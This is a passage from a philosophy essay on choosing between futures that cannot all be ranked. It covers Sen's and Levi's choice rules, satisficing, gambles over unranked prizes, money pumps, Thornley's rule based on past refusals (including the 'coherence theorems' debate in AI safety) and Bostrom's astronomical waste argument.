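We can make satisficing fit Sen's definitions by redefining "better than" so that one future is better than another only if the first reaches the threshold and the second doesn't. Under this coarser relation, every good enough future is undominated, including A-minus. But the change only hides the problem, because a future without the disease is still better in the ordinary sense. Jitendranath considers a similar redescription of Slote's view, in which the satisficer does optimize, by choosing whatever is "most good enough". Satisficers who reject this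 redescription can appeal to an option's absolute merits or to a threshold on the scale of goodness, but Jitendranath thinks any way of setting the threshold is arbitrary.

Tyson derives satisficing from limited perception. In his theory, the chooser has preferences but doesn't notice all of them, and notices fewer as the menu grows. His only constraint on perception is that a preference noticed on a large menu is also noticed on any smaller menu that contains both options. He illustrates this with four options, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, worth 0, 1, 2 and 3. On the full menu, the chooser notices only that *w* is worse than the rest, and so accepts *x*, *y* or *z*. Without *w*, the choice is simple enough for the chooser to notice that *z* is better than both *x* and *y*, and to accept only *z*.

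Two of Tyson's axioms distinguish this behaviour from Sen's:

- **Contraction.** An option that is acceptable on a large menu stays acceptable on any smaller menu that contains it.
- **Strong Expansion.** When a menu grows, if any option from the old menu is acceptable on the new one, then every option that was acceptable on the old menu stays acceptable.

Tyson's chooser breaks Contraction, because *x* was acceptable among four options but not among three. Sen's rule always obeys it, because removing options cannot introduce a better one. Tyson's chooser obeys Strong Expansion, but Sen's rule can break it. When the only options are B and A-minus, Sen's rule permits both. Once A is added, it still permits B but no longer permits A-minus, which breaks the axiom. A chooser who obeys the axiom and still accepts B must also still accept A-minus.

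Tyson proved that, when the set of options is finite, anyone who obeys Strong Expansion and whose choices between pairs never form a cycle behaves like a satisficer. Their choices can be described by giving each option a value and each menu a threshold. We can't tell from these choices whether the underlying preferences are complete, since someone who fails to notice some of their preferences may choose just as they would if they didn't have them.

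This supports Simon's version of satisficing but not Slote's. In Tyson's model, a chooser rejects an option as soon as they notice that another is better, so someone who understands that A-minus is A with an avoidable flaw would reject A-minus. The model fits people who compare thousands of complicated futures and overlook an easy improvement. It explains their choice, but it doesn't show that they would be right to refuse the improvement once somebody pointed it out.

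### Levi's rule

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a different test, which he called *V-admissibility*, in *Hard Choices* (1986). As *Optimization and Beyond* describes it, a chooser has several permissible value functions, and every weighted average of them is permissible too. An option is V-admissible if it is optimal on at least one permissible function, and the chooser may pick any V-admissible option.

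Suppose two scales are admissible, one favouring quality of life and the other favouring numbers.

| Future | Scale 1 (favours quality) | Scale 2 (favours numbers) |
|---|---|---|
| Few and flourishing | 10 | 0 |
| Many and modest | 0 | 10 |
| Compromise | 4 | 4 |

Compromise beats each of the other futures on one scale, so it is undominated and Sen's rule permits it. Levi's rule forbids it, because it isn't best on either scale or on any weighted average of the two. Whatever the weights, one of the extreme futures scores at least 5, while Compromise always scores 4. If Compromise scored 6 on both scales, equal weights would put it first, and Levi's rule would permit it. These verdicts don't depend on the scales' arbitrary units, because multiplying one scale by ten changes which weights put Compromise first, but not whether any do.

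This is consistent with Sen's observation that every undominated option is best under some compatible complete ordering. Compromise comes first, for example, if we rank these three futures by the lower of their two scores. Sen allows any compatible ordering, including that one, whereas Levi considers only the permissible value functions and their averages.

Levi's rule is easier to defend if the chooser can toss a coin. An even chance of the two extreme futures has an expected score of 5 on both scales, which is better than Compromise, so Sen's rule also forbids Compromise when this gamble is available. Without the gamble, Levi's rule seems too strict, since a person who picks Compromise rejects no better option.

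On the other hand, Sen's rule can be very lenient. Suppose one future scores 1 on the first scale and 2 on the second, and a series of rivals score 1.5 and 0.5, 1.1 and 0.9, 1.01 and 0.99, and so on. Every rival is undominated because it scores higher than the first future on the first scale. Yet the series approaches a future that scores 1 on both scales, which is worse than the first future. *A Maximum Theorem for Incomplete Preferences* (2020) points out that undominated options can converge on a suboptimal one in this way when preferences are incomplete. Sen's rule permits the future that scores 1.01 and 0.99, even though it gives up a lot on the second scale for very little on the first. Levi's rule excludes that future as long as the rival that scores 1.5 and 0.5 is also available.

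If the disease lowers A-minus's score on every scale, A scores higher on any average, so both rules forbid knowingly choosing A-minus when A is available.

### Jitendranath's objections

Jitendranath calls a situation a *hard choice* when the agent has no rationally justified choice. He argues that unranked options produce hard choices, and that Sen's rule wrongly implies they don't.

Jitendranath first objects using the case of Sophie's Choice. A Nazi guard tells Sophie, a prisoner in a concentration camp, that only one of her two children will live and that she must choose which. The two options seem unranked. If so, neither is dominated, and by Sen's rule Sophie has a justified choice and doesn't face a hard one. Jitendranath replies that if this is not a hard choice, no choice is.

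The second objection is a proof that three principles cannot all be true:

- **E.** Hard choices exist.
- **ERC** (Existence of Reasons for Choice). Suppose a menu is not a hard choice, and choosing between a new option and any option selected from that menu is not a hard choice either. Then adding the new option doesn't create a hard choice.
- **M.** If a menu has an undominated option, it is not a hard choice.

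Suppose, for example, that a doctor has diagnosed tuberculosis and a nurse then raises COVID-19 as a possibility. ERC implies that if the doctor can decide between the two, the doctor still has a justified diagnosis.

The proof builds menus one option at a time. A menu with one option has an undominated option, so by M it is not a hard choice. The same is true of any pair, because two options can't each be better than the other. If an option is added to a menu that is not a hard choice, the new option and any option selected from the old menu form a pair, which is not a hard choice, so by ERC the larger menu isn't one either. Repeating this step covers every finite menu, so there are no hard choices, which contradicts E. Jitendranath keeps E and ERC and rejects M.

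The proof needs ERC only to cover circular rankings. When "better than" never runs in a circle, as in any partial ordering, every finite menu has an undominated option by Sen's theorem, so M alone implies that no finite menu is a hard choice. The dispute about partial orderings is therefore about E, and most of the support for E comes from cases like Sophie's.

Tenenbaum (2024), in *The Hardness of the Practical Might*, starts from the opposite puzzle of why such choices should be hard at all if it is permissible to choose any option that isn't worse than another. One answer is that a choice can be hard in some sense even when it has a justified option. Sophie's choice is agonizing because she loses a child whatever she does and the guard has made her take part in the killing. Her agony would be the same if saving one child were exactly as good as saving the other. Both options would then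 be optimal, and Jitendranath accepts that a menu with an optimal option is not a hard choice. So her agony isn't evidence that she has no justified choice.

Suppose the guard will kill both children if Sophie refuses to choose. Saving either child is better than that, so under Sen's rule she should not refuse. On the view that no choice is justified, she gets no such guidance.

Jitendranath also responds to Buridan's ass. He thinks starving would be so bad that the donkey has a reason to rank the two haystacks symmetrically, which would make both optimal and Sen's rule unnecessary. But both haystacks prevent starvation, so how bad starving would be doesn't affect how they compare. The small-improvement test distinguishes haystacks that are equally good from haystacks that can't be ranked. If they were equally good, adding a carrot to one would make it better than the other. If the donkey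 still can't rank them after the carrot is added, it should eat anyway, and Sen's rule explains why that is permissible.

He also replies that when more information could make it possible to rank the options, people should look for it instead of treating the options as equal. He describes a doctor early in the COVID-19 pandemic who must decide whether to prescribe drugs with uncertain benefits and serious side effects. This is good advice if the patient can wait, but Sen's argument is about choices that can't be delayed.

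Jitendranath is much more permissive about circular rankings. If *a* is better than *b*, *b* is better than *c*, and *c* is better than *a*, he lets the agent pick any of the three. He defends this with principles about how choices from small menus should carry over to larger ones. Even so, it is odd to permit options that are worse than an available alternative while finding no justification for options that aren't worse than any.

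### When every option can be improved on

Sen's guarantee of an undominated option holds for finite menus. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes a puzzle by the philosopher John Pollock about when to drink EverBetter Wine, which goes on improving forever. Whatever date you pick, a later one would have been better, so every date is dominated and Sen's rule permits none of them. A drinker who insists on an undominated date never drinks the wine, just as a donkey that insists on an optimal haystack never eats.

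The sensible response is to decide how good the wine has to be and drink it once it is that good. Here satisficing can be defended without appealing to limited search or to Slote's moderation. Tucker lists the lack of a best option among the considerations that can justify taking less, and would call this motivated submaximization. Bradley's objection is also much weaker here, since every available choice prevents something better.

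Philosophers of religion have studied the same problem with worlds as the options. Van Inwagen's *Improvable Creations* (2024) begins with the argument that God must create the best, there is no best, and therefore there is no God. Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder's *How an Unsurpassable Being Can Create a Surpassable World* (1994) is a well-known response to this argument. They imagine Jove, an omnipotent and morally unsurpassable being who must choose a world to create even though, for any world he might pick, there is a better one. Jove rules out the worlds that aren't good enough and lets a randomizer choose among the rest.

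The philosopher William Rowe objected that such a being could be morally surpassed. The Howard-Snyders discuss this objection in a second paper, *The Real Problem of No Best World* (1996). They compare Jove, who randomly selects world number 777, with Thor, who is in the same predicament but deliberately selects number 888. If Thor is morally better than Jove, someone who selects number 999 is presumably better than Thor, and so on without end.

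Yu objects in *The Creation of a Surpassable World* that choosing a threshold may raise the same problem as choosing a world. If there is no highest screening criterion, Jove could always have used a stricter one. Similarly, the wine drinker who waits for a certain quality could have waited for a higher one. But this regress shows only that no threshold is best. It would show that no threshold is permissible if a permissible choice had to be undominated, but on these menus that requirement leads to never drinking the wine and never creating a world.

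Infinite menus raise a further problem when their options are only partially ordered. Suppose A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on are an endless series of versions of A, each better than the last, and B is unranked with all of them. Every version of A is dominated by the next, so B is the only undominated option. Applied mechanically, Sen's rule would require B, even though B is no better than any version of A. It seems wrong to rule out every version of A just because a better one always exists. A threshold avoids this result by letting the chooser stop at a version of A that is good enough.

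Some infinite menus do have undominated options. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) cites Hugo Sonnenschein's 1971 proof that undominated options exist if the preferences are continuous and convex and the menu is non-empty, compact and convex. Roughly, a compact menu is bounded and includes its limits, and a convex menu contains every mixture of its options. The wine menu has no undominated option because its dates have no upper bound. A bounded menu can also lack one if it leaves out a limit. If a civilization could devote any share of its resources below 100% to some good purpose, and more were always better, every share would be dominated by a larger one.

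The second kind of failure hardly matters in practice, because nobody needs to distinguish 99.9999% from 99.99999%, and rounding the shares makes the menu finite. The first kind would matter if a civilization could last forever or grow without limit. If its time and resources are finite, its menu of futures is probably close enough to finite for Sen's rule to apply. A chooser who settles for A-minus then can't defend that choice by saying that every other option could have been improved on too.

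## Two tests of partial orderings: gambles and sequences of choices

Sen's rule is easiest to apply when the chooser picks once from a menu of known outcomes. People who try to shape the long-term future are rarely in that position, because a policy may lead to any of several futures and later decisions may change the outcome. Uncertainty and repeated choice both cause problems for partial orderings. Plausible principles conflict when applied to gambles between unranked prizes, and a sequence of permissible choices can leave the chooser with something worse than what they started with.

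### Hare's two boxes

The standard puzzle about gambles comes from Caspar Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010). Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* tells it with two holidays, skiing in the Alps and a trip to the beach. You can't rank them, and adding $20 to either wouldn't change that. Someone tosses a fair coin to decide which holiday voucher goes into which of two opaque boxes, then adds $20 to the larger box. You may take one box.

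| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Larger box | Skiing + $20 | Beach + $20 |
| Regular box | Beach | Skiing |

However the coin landed, you have no preference between the contents of the larger box and those of the regular one, which suggests you may take either. But the larger box offers the same even chance of each holiday as the regular box, plus $20, which suggests you must take the larger box.

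The puzzle also arises for futures. A has a small population living very well, and B has a far larger population living less well. A-minus and B-minus are the same futures with the avoidable disease. Suppose one policy includes the cure and another doesn't, and each is equally likely to be the one that leads to the larger population. The invented scores in brackets are for two scales, one favouring quality of life and the other favouring population size.

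| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the cure | A (9, 5) | B (6, 10) | 7.5 and 7.5 |
| Without the cure | B-minus (5, 9) | A-minus (8, 4) | 6.5 and 6.5 |

The two futures in each column are unranked, yet the policy with the cure has the higher expected score on both scales.

Hare worked out two theories that give conflicting answers to this problem. *Prospectism* considers every coherent way of completing your preferences and permits an option if it has the highest expected utility under at least one of them. The larger box beats the regular one under all of them, so you must take it. *Deferentialism* lets you defer to your better-informed self. If you could see into both boxes, you would have no preference, so you may take either now. Hare leans towards prospectism. Levi's rule also judges options by their prospects, as does a rule of Sen's for risky choices,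 according to Doody. The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield sides with deferentialism, as do Bales, Cohen and Handfield in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*.

### The case for taking either box

Bales and colleagues defend *Competitiveness*, the principle that an option is permissible if, in every state of the world, its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative. They see it as a natural extension of dominance reasoning to preferences with gaps.

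Hare had argued that the money is a reason to take the larger box and that nothing counts as a reason to take the other. Bales and colleagues reply that people want extra money other things being equal, and here other things are never equal, because getting the money always means forgoing a different prize. They also show that assessing the components of a prize separately can go badly wrong. In their example, a charity tosses a coin to decide which of two boxes gets a voucher for formal clothes and which gets a voucher for casual clothes. It adds a dollar to the right box and, if the coin landed heads, a suit to both. You very much want a suit together with the casual voucher, and only the left box can contain that combination. The left box is plainly the better choice, but a component-by-component comparison seems to favour the right box, because both boxes offer equal chances of each voucher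 and of the suit, and only the right box has the dollar.

This undermines Hare's argument from reasons more than prospectism, which evaluates whole outcomes and can also recommend the left box. Another of their objections is more damaging to prospectism. Suppose a die determines the contents, giving the larger box a one-in-six chance of holding the skiing voucher and a five-in-six chance of holding the beach voucher. Prospectism then permits either box, since someone who much preferred skiing would do better with the regular one. They find it odd that such a firm requirement should depend on exactly balanced odds.

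The balance can be less exact if the bonus is large and the admissible scales don't differ too much. With the scores above, the policy with the cure is better whenever the chance of heads is between a third and 60%. Outside that range the two policies are unranked, and Sen's rule permits leaving people with the disease. So even on the stricter view, a partial ordering sometimes permits forgoing a free improvement, provided the policies also differ in their chances of leading to A or B.

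### The case for the better prospect

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that you are not always permitted to defer to your better-informed self. Suppose one bet pays a good prize on heads and a slightly better one on tails, and another bet swaps the prizes. You know that your better-informed self won't be indifferent between the bets, yet you should be indifferent now. A defender of deference has to explain why you may copy that self's lack of preference but not its lack of indifference.

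They also argue against a stronger principle, on which a gamble must be preferred if it is never worse than another and sometimes better. Bales and colleagues find a principle of this kind appealing, though their argument doesn't rely on it. Consider three gambles over three equally likely states:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A | B | A-minus |
| G2 | A-minus | A | B |
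| G3 | B | A-minus | A |

In state 1, G1 gives A while G2 gives only A-minus, and in the other two states their outcomes cannot be ranked against each other. The stronger principle therefore ranks G1 above G2. By the same reasoning, it ranks G2 above G3 and G3 above G1. These rankings form a cycle, even though all three gambles offer the same chances of the same prizes.

Their positive argument starts from choices that involve no gaps. Call someone *coin-flip indifferent* between two outcomes if they don't mind which one comes with heads and which with tails. Almost anyone would be coin-flip indifferent between an apple and poison, and between an orange and poison. Francis and Gustafsson prove that anyone who is must also be coin-flip indifferent between the apple and the orange. The proof needs transitivity and the *Sure-Thing Principle*, which lets a chooser ignore any state in which two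 gambles have the same outcome. For futures, early extinction can replace the poison. Someone who is coin-flip indifferent between A and extinction, and between B and extinction, must also be coin-flip indifferent between A and B. Swapping A and B between heads and tails turns the regular box into the larger box without its $20. Adding the money back improves it in both states, so the larger box is better than the regular one.

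Doody also has a case that is awkward for prospectism. You can pay $2.50 from the bonus to get the larger box for certain, leaving you with a holiday and $17.50. Or you can roll a die and get the regular box on a one and the larger box with the full $20 on any other number. Rolling the die is not worse in any state, and five times out of six it is better by $2.50. But its expected bonus is only $16.67, so a prospectist who values money linearly has to pay the $2.50. Doody thinks that defenders of prospectism need to explain this, and that their opponents have a similar problem, because they should probably give up transitivity.

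The prospectist's position seems easier to accept. The fee works like insurance against missing the $20, and people often buy insurance they will probably not need. Giving up transitivity would be a much more serious problem for the defender of unranked futures, since the idea of a partial ordering depends on it.

### Sharing the sugar between people

A prospectist can take the larger box and still say that one gamble is better than another only if at least one of its possible prizes is better than at least one of the other's. The larger box meets this condition, because skiing with $20 is better than skiing without it. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, show that even this weak condition causes trouble once a gamble affects more than one person. Their proof uses two principles:

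- **Negative Dominance.** If no possible outcome of one lottery is at least as good as any possible outcome of another, it isn't the better lottery.
- **Personal Good.** Suppose every possible person has the same chance of existing under two lotteries. If one lottery improves somebody's chances of a good life and worsens nobody's, it is better overall.

In the strict sense used here, a person's chances improve only if, for every level of quality, the person is at least as likely as before to get a life at least that good, and for some level more likely.

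Now take two people, Patricia and Quentin, and two lives that can't be ranked against each other, one as an artist and one as a banker. "Artist-plus" is a slightly better version of the artist's life that still can't be ranked against the banker's.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Patricia artist, Quentin banker | Patricia banker, Quentin artist |
| Lottery 2 | Patricia artist-plus, Quentin artist | Both bankers |

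The proof has four steps:

1. Compare an outcome in which both are artists, or both are bankers, with an outcome in which one is an artist and the other a banker. Only one person's life differs, and it differs between two unranked lives. So the outcomes are unranked too.
2. Improving Patricia's life slightly in the outcome with two artists doesn't change this, just as whipped cream didn't settle the comparison between a pie and a sorbet.
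3. Both outcomes of Lottery 2 are therefore unranked with both outcomes of Lottery 1, and by Negative Dominance, Lottery 2 is not better.
4. Patricia has an even chance of artist-plus or banker instead of artist or banker. Quentin's chances are the same in both lotteries. By Personal Good, Lottery 2 is better, which contradicts step 3.

The same proof works if we replace the banker's life with never existing, and the artist's life with one whose addition makes the world neither better nor worse. It also works with whole groups in place of Patricia and Quentin. That version covers gaps that come from trading off total welfare against average welfare or equality, as long as swapping one group's distribution of lives for another always produces an unranked pair. The gap between A and B is plausibly of this kind, so someone who thinks it is real can't easily dismiss the result as applying only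 to careers.

### What a defender of unranked futures can give up

The three people who proved the result draw different conclusions from it. Spears takes it as an argument against unranked options, Lederman rejects Negative Dominance, and Tarsney rejects Personal Good.

Some reasons to reject Personal Good have nothing to do with gaps. Egalitarians may prefer a lottery that makes everyone equally well off, whichever way the coin lands, to one that gives everyone slightly better chances but always leaves one person with nothing. Infinite cases also cast doubt on the principle. Tarsney and colleagues describe a population that grows in groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with a one-third chance of stopping at each stage. The last group has lives at −1, and everyone before them has lives at +1. The last group always outnumbers all the earlier groups combined by one, so the total is certain to be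 −1, even though each person who exists has a two-thirds chance of a good life. Swapping the good and bad lives makes the total certain to be +1 but cuts each person's chance of a good life to one-third. Personal Good implies that the first lottery is better, while Negative Dominance implies that it is not, if outcomes are ranked by total welfare. On that view of welfare, at least one of the two principles is therefore not universally true.

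Personal Good still seems hard to give up in finite cases. Hare (2016), in *Should we wish well to all?*, argues that we should do what is best in expectation for everybody, because dealing with a group can consist of many dealings with individuals, and in each of these it is fine to act in the individual's expected interests.

Negative Dominance initially seems just as compelling. In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman (2023) imagines Mira, who loves both marbles and matchsticks but can't rank what she has against a trade that gives her four of one and takes away two of the other. If a coin toss decides which kind she gains and which she loses, she gains one of each on average. But if she prefers neither trade to what she has, and has no taste for gambling, she seems to have no basis for preferring the toss. Lederman nevertheless shows that two modest assumptions require her to prefer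 it. One is that she values a gamble over marbles alone, or matchsticks alone, at its average yield. The other is *Independence*, which says that replacing part of a gamble with something at least as good never makes the gamble worse.

Francis and Gustafsson give a more everyday counterexample. You can choose between a job with a fixed package of $160,000 a year and 35 days of holiday, and a gamble with equal chances of $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The fixed package offers more pay and more holiday than the gamble does on average, so it is reasonable to prefer it. But you might be unable to rank it against either of the packages the gamble could give you.

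If the gaps come from vagueness, there is also a good explanation of why Negative Dominance fails. On any precise ranking of the two lives, one of Lottery 2's outcomes is better than both of Lottery 1's. If the artist's life is at least as good as the banker's, the better outcome is the one with two artists. Otherwise, it is the one with two bankers. So it is definitely true that some outcome of Lottery 2 is better, but it is indefinite which one. Tarsney and colleagues suggest replacing Negative Dominance with a principle that requires only this.

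Evaluating prospects by their expected scores on several scales already conflicts with Negative Dominance. In the example that separated Levi's rule from Sen's, an even chance of the two extreme futures is better than Compromise, although neither extreme future is better than Compromise. Anyone who represents a partial ordering in this way should therefore reject Negative Dominance and keep Personal Good.

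Someone who uses a partial ordering to justify settling for a good enough future can therefore no longer defend a policy by pointing out that none of the futures it might lead to is worse than any future the alternative might lead to, because the policy itself may still be worse. That defence would have been the most useful one, since every policy aimed at the far future is a gamble. They could preserve it by keeping Negative Dominance, but then they would have to deny that it is always better to improve some people's prospects when nobody else's get worse, which few people who settle for a good enough future on behalf of billions of others would want to do.

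### From A to B to A-minus

The other test is a sequence of choices whose outcomes are certain. Suppose history is heading for A. The chooser switches to B, which Sen's rule permits because A and B are unranked. Later the chooser can switch from B to A-minus, and the rule permits this too because those two are also unranked. The result is the same as A except for a disease that the chooser could have prevented by staying with A.

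Philosophers use stories of this form to argue for requirements of rationality. Gustafsson (2022) explains in *Money-Pump Arguments* that such an argument describes a possible situation in which someone who breaks the requirement, but is otherwise rational, pays for something they could have kept for free, despite knowing from the start which choices are coming. Bales and colleagues describe a version for incomplete preferences in which someone swaps A for B, pays ten cents to upgrade B to a slightly better B-plus, and then swaps B-plus for A. They have A again but ten cents less, and they can repeat the cycle.

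Sen's rule doesn't limit how far this decline can go. A chooser can start at A (9 and 5) and move to B (6 and 10), then to A-minus (8 and 4), B-minus (5 and 9), and a version of A with two flaws (7 and 3). Every move is between unranked futures, and each round trip takes a point off both scores. After four round trips, A has fallen to 5 and 1. A threshold would stop the decline. If "good enough" means at least 4 on each scale, the chooser can reach A-minus and B-minus but not the version of A with two flaws. This is a reason to combine Sen's rule with a threshold when choices come in sequence, although the threshold doesn't prevent the first loss.

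The money pump is a weaker argument against partial orderings than against cyclic ones. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A wants to make every swap, while someone whose options are unranked may swap or refuse. Francis and Gustafsson acknowledge that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best pumps against cyclic ones.

### Choice rules with a memory

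One of the assumptions is that a rational chooser looks only at the options still available and ignores the path that led to them. Without this assumption, the chooser can avoid the loss in several ways.

A chooser who knows the whole sequence in advance can choose between three plans: keep A, switch to B and stay there, or switch to B and then to A-minus. Sen's rule, applied to these plans, rules out the third. The chooser then has to stick to the chosen plan when the opportunity to switch again arrives.

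A chooser who doesn't know what is coming can look back instead. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, suggests a rule of never choosing an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. Let *H* be the set of options that the chooser has turned down and *M*(*S*) the undominated options on the current menu *S*. The permissible options are then

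*C*(*S*, *H*) = {*x* in *M*(*S*) : no *h* in *H* is better than *x*}.

After giving up A for B, the chooser has A in *H*. A-minus is worse than A, so only B is permissible when the menu is B and A-minus. Someone who reached the same menu without having had A could choose either.

The rule should apply only when it leaves at least one permissible option. If an accident later destroys B and leaves A-minus as the only alternative to extinction, neither option is permissible, and a chooser who followed the rule literally would be unable to choose.

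Critics of Thornley's rule say that it in effect changes the chooser's preferences. They argue that a person who always takes B over A-minus after refusing A behaves as if they preferred B, so their ordering has become more complete. The critics are partly right, because the rule does settle the choice between B and A-minus in practice. But it settles that choice only for someone who has refused A, and it doesn't imply that B is the better future. Before any refusals, the person still reliably takes A over A-minus, while sometimes taking B over A and sometimes A-minus over B. No single value function fits that pattern, since A and A-minus can't both be tied with B if A is better than A-minus.

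### Do coherence theorems require completeness?

According to Thornley, AI safety researchers have for about fifteen years cited "coherence theorems", which supposedly state that an agent is liable to follow strategies that another available strategy dominates unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. If such theorems existed, anyone who acted on a partial ordering would be open to avoidable losses.

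Thornley denies that there are any coherence theorems. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that preferences satisfying certain axioms can be represented by expected utility, but completeness is one of those axioms, so the theorem can't establish it. The arguments for completeness are money pumps. *There are no coherence theorems* points out that the conclusions of these arguments are not theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions that might be false.

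The post drew strong objections. Some readers thought the title was wrong, because the theorems are real and do concern a kind of coherence. One reader proposed supplying the missing step by swapping a chooser's unranked options in whichever direction completes a money pump, assuming that a chooser with no preference won't object. That assumption fails for a chooser whose rule takes earlier choices into account. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) later presented what is recognizably a coherence theorem, but for a setting without chance, where each action fully determines the next state and values concern only the state at some final time.

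Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a "coherence theorem". Thornley has the better argument on the narrower question of whether a chooser must have complete preferences to avoid starting with A and ending up with A-minus, because his rule avoids that loss while leaving A and B unranked. His opponents could still be right that advanced AI systems will have complete preferences, but that prediction doesn't bear on whether people are irrational to leave some futures unranked.

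### Generations that do not share a plan

Rabinowicz suggests that the set-ups used to exploit people who violate such constraints all depend on the person making each decision separately. In the path from A to A-minus, the loss is possible because the chooser considers each swap on its own. A single person can remedy this by making a plan or remembering past refusals. A civilization that chooses between futures over several centuries may be unable to do either.

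Suppose one generation gives up A for B, and its grandchildren can keep B or switch to A-minus. The grandchildren never turned A down. They may not know it was ever possible, and they may weigh quality of life against numbers differently. If the rule applies only to each generation's own refusals, the grandchildren may choose A-minus, and the generations together move from A to A-minus, which the rule would have stopped a single person from doing. If it also applies to their ancestors' refusals, it forbids A-minus because of a choice they had no part in, even though their two remaining options are unranked. It is hard to see what reason they would have to obey, since refusing A-minus wouldn't bring A back.

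A constitution or treaty could carry a plan from one generation to the next, and an archive could preserve a record of what earlier people refused. These would help if later generations accepted that they were part of a common project. But those generations would be free to amend the constitution, and they might have good reasons to do so if they had learned something their ancestors didn't know.

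The burden therefore falls mainly on the generation that still has A. One of Gustafsson's arguments for completeness uses a precautionary principle, which says to avoid any situation in which you could make yourself worse off, but not better off, than if you had stayed out of it. This seems too cautious for one person, who can enter the situation and not make the bad choice. But a generation can't ensure that its successors will avoid the bad choice. So the principle is more plausible for generations than for individuals, even if it fails as a general argument that preferences must be complete.

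Treating the successors' decision as a gamble gives a less sweeping answer. Let *p* be the probability that they will switch from B to A-minus. Giving up A then has an expected score of 6 + 2*p* on the first scale and 10 − 6*p* on the second, compared with 9 and 5 for keeping A. The score on the first scale is always below 9, and the score on the second is below 5 when *p* is greater than 5/6. So if the present generation is more than about 83% sure that its successors will switch, giving up A is worse on both scales and Sen's rule forbids it. Below that probability, keeping A and giving it up are unranked, so the rule permits giving up A even though this may well lead to A-minus.

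In that case people can end up with a future worse than one given up earlier, even though nobody chose a worse option over a better one that was still available. This is the best excuse for choosing A-minus that a partial ordering can provide. It covers a generation whose inherited options don't include A, but not one that can still choose A and settles for A-minus because it is good enough. It also doesn't cover a single long-lived chooser who reaches A-minus by way of B. If they apply Sen's rule afresh at every step, the same reasoning permits every further loss, and if they remember what they have turned down, they can't choose A-minus while B is available.

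## The astronomical waste argument under a partial ordering

A generation can choose between A and B only if people survive to reach one of them. Many people who think about the long-term future therefore worry less about which good future comes about than about whether any does. Their best-known argument, the astronomical waste argument, measures every future by a single total. Even if some futures cannot be ranked, the argument is often hard to avoid, because a partial ordering still ranks many pairs of futures.

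### Bostrom's trade between risk and delay

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many possible lives humanity loses by delaying settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains the Milky Way. He assumed it has about 10¹³ stars. If each could sustain ten billion people, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people at a time. With lives of about a century, each second of delay would lose roughly 10¹⁴ lives. If computers built around the stars could run conscious minds, the loss would rise to about 10²⁹ lives per second.

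Bostrom concluded from these numbers that safety matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny fraction of what they offer. An *existential catastrophe*, meaning the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential, would waste nearly all of it. Bostrom calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

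His argument has roughly the following steps. The notes in italics say whether each step needs a complete ordering.

1. People could use the resources of the reachable universe to support an enormous number of lives worth living. *No. This is a factual claim.*
2. One future is better than another if and only if it contains more welfare in total. *Yes. Of any two totals, one is larger or they are equal, so this ranks every pair of futures.*
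3. An existential catastrophe would forfeit nearly all of that welfare, while a delay of decades would forfeit very little. *No. This compares only a few futures.*
4. One prospect is better than another if and only if its expected total is higher. *Yes. This ranks every pair of prospects.*
5. People ought to choose the best available prospect. *Yes, in general. Under a partial ordering there may be no best one.*
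6. So people ought to make reducing existential risk their first priority.

The conclusion can hold without the complete ordering, provided that reducing the risk is better on every admissible scale. This condition is fairly weak when risk reduction is weighed against delay. Suppose the future has a positive value *L* on some scale, spread equally over the *T* years its resources last. A one-percentage-point cut in risk adds 0.01 × *L* in expectation, and a delay of *d* years subtracts (*d*/*T*) × *L*. *L* cancels, so the cut is worth any delay shorter than 0.01 × *T*, which is ten million years if *T* is a billion years. The result can therefore be the same on scales that assign the future very different values.

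### A one-point cut against a benefit today

*L* no longer drops out when the alternative to reducing risk is a benefit for people alive now. Suppose you can either lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point or provide a present benefit for certain. Each scale's unit is arbitrary, so we can assign extinction a value of 0 and the benefit a value of 1 on every scale. *L* is then the value of the surviving future as a multiple of the benefit. Let *L*-min and *L*-max be its lowest and highest values across the admissible scales.

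The cut is worth 0.01 × *L* in expectation. Ignoring exact ties, it is better than the benefit only if 0.01 × *L*-min exceeds 1, so the future must be worth more than a hundred times the benefit on every scale. The figures below are invented.

| *L*-min | *L*-max | Value of the cut on the lowest scale | Value of the cut on the highest scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 10³⁰ | 10,000 | 10²⁸ | The cut is better |
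| 10 | 10³⁰ | 0.1 | 10²⁸ | Unranked |
| 0 | 10³⁰ | 0 | 10²⁸ | Unranked |
| −1,000 | 10³⁰ | −10 | 10²⁸ | Unranked |
| 10 | 50 | 0.1 | 0.5 | The benefit is better |

In the top row, the scales differ by a factor of 10²⁴ in the value they assign to the future, and the cut still ranks higher. Someone who rejects Bostrom's conclusion because futures are unranked therefore needs an admissible scale on which the future has little, no or negative value, not just deep disagreement about how good the future could be.

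If *L*-min is 10, a cut of eleven points would outweigh the benefit, so a large enough cut closes the gap. If *L*-min is zero, no cut is large enough. If *L*-min is negative, then on at least one scale a reduction in extinction risk isn't an improvement, even if it requires no sacrifice.

A third option could be a half-point cut in risk that costs as much as the full cut. When *L*-min is 10 and *L*-max is 10³⁰, the present benefit is unranked against both cuts, but the half-point cut is worse than the full cut on every scale. The three options have the same structure as B, A and A-minus. Sen's rule permits choosing the benefit or the full cut, but it doesn't permit settling for the half-point cut on the grounds that it is good enough. The two cuts would be unranked only if some scale had a negative *L*. A partial ordering can therefore permit spending money on something other than reducing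 risk, but it permits a smaller reduction at the same cost only if survival itself might be bad.

### What the future would have to be worth

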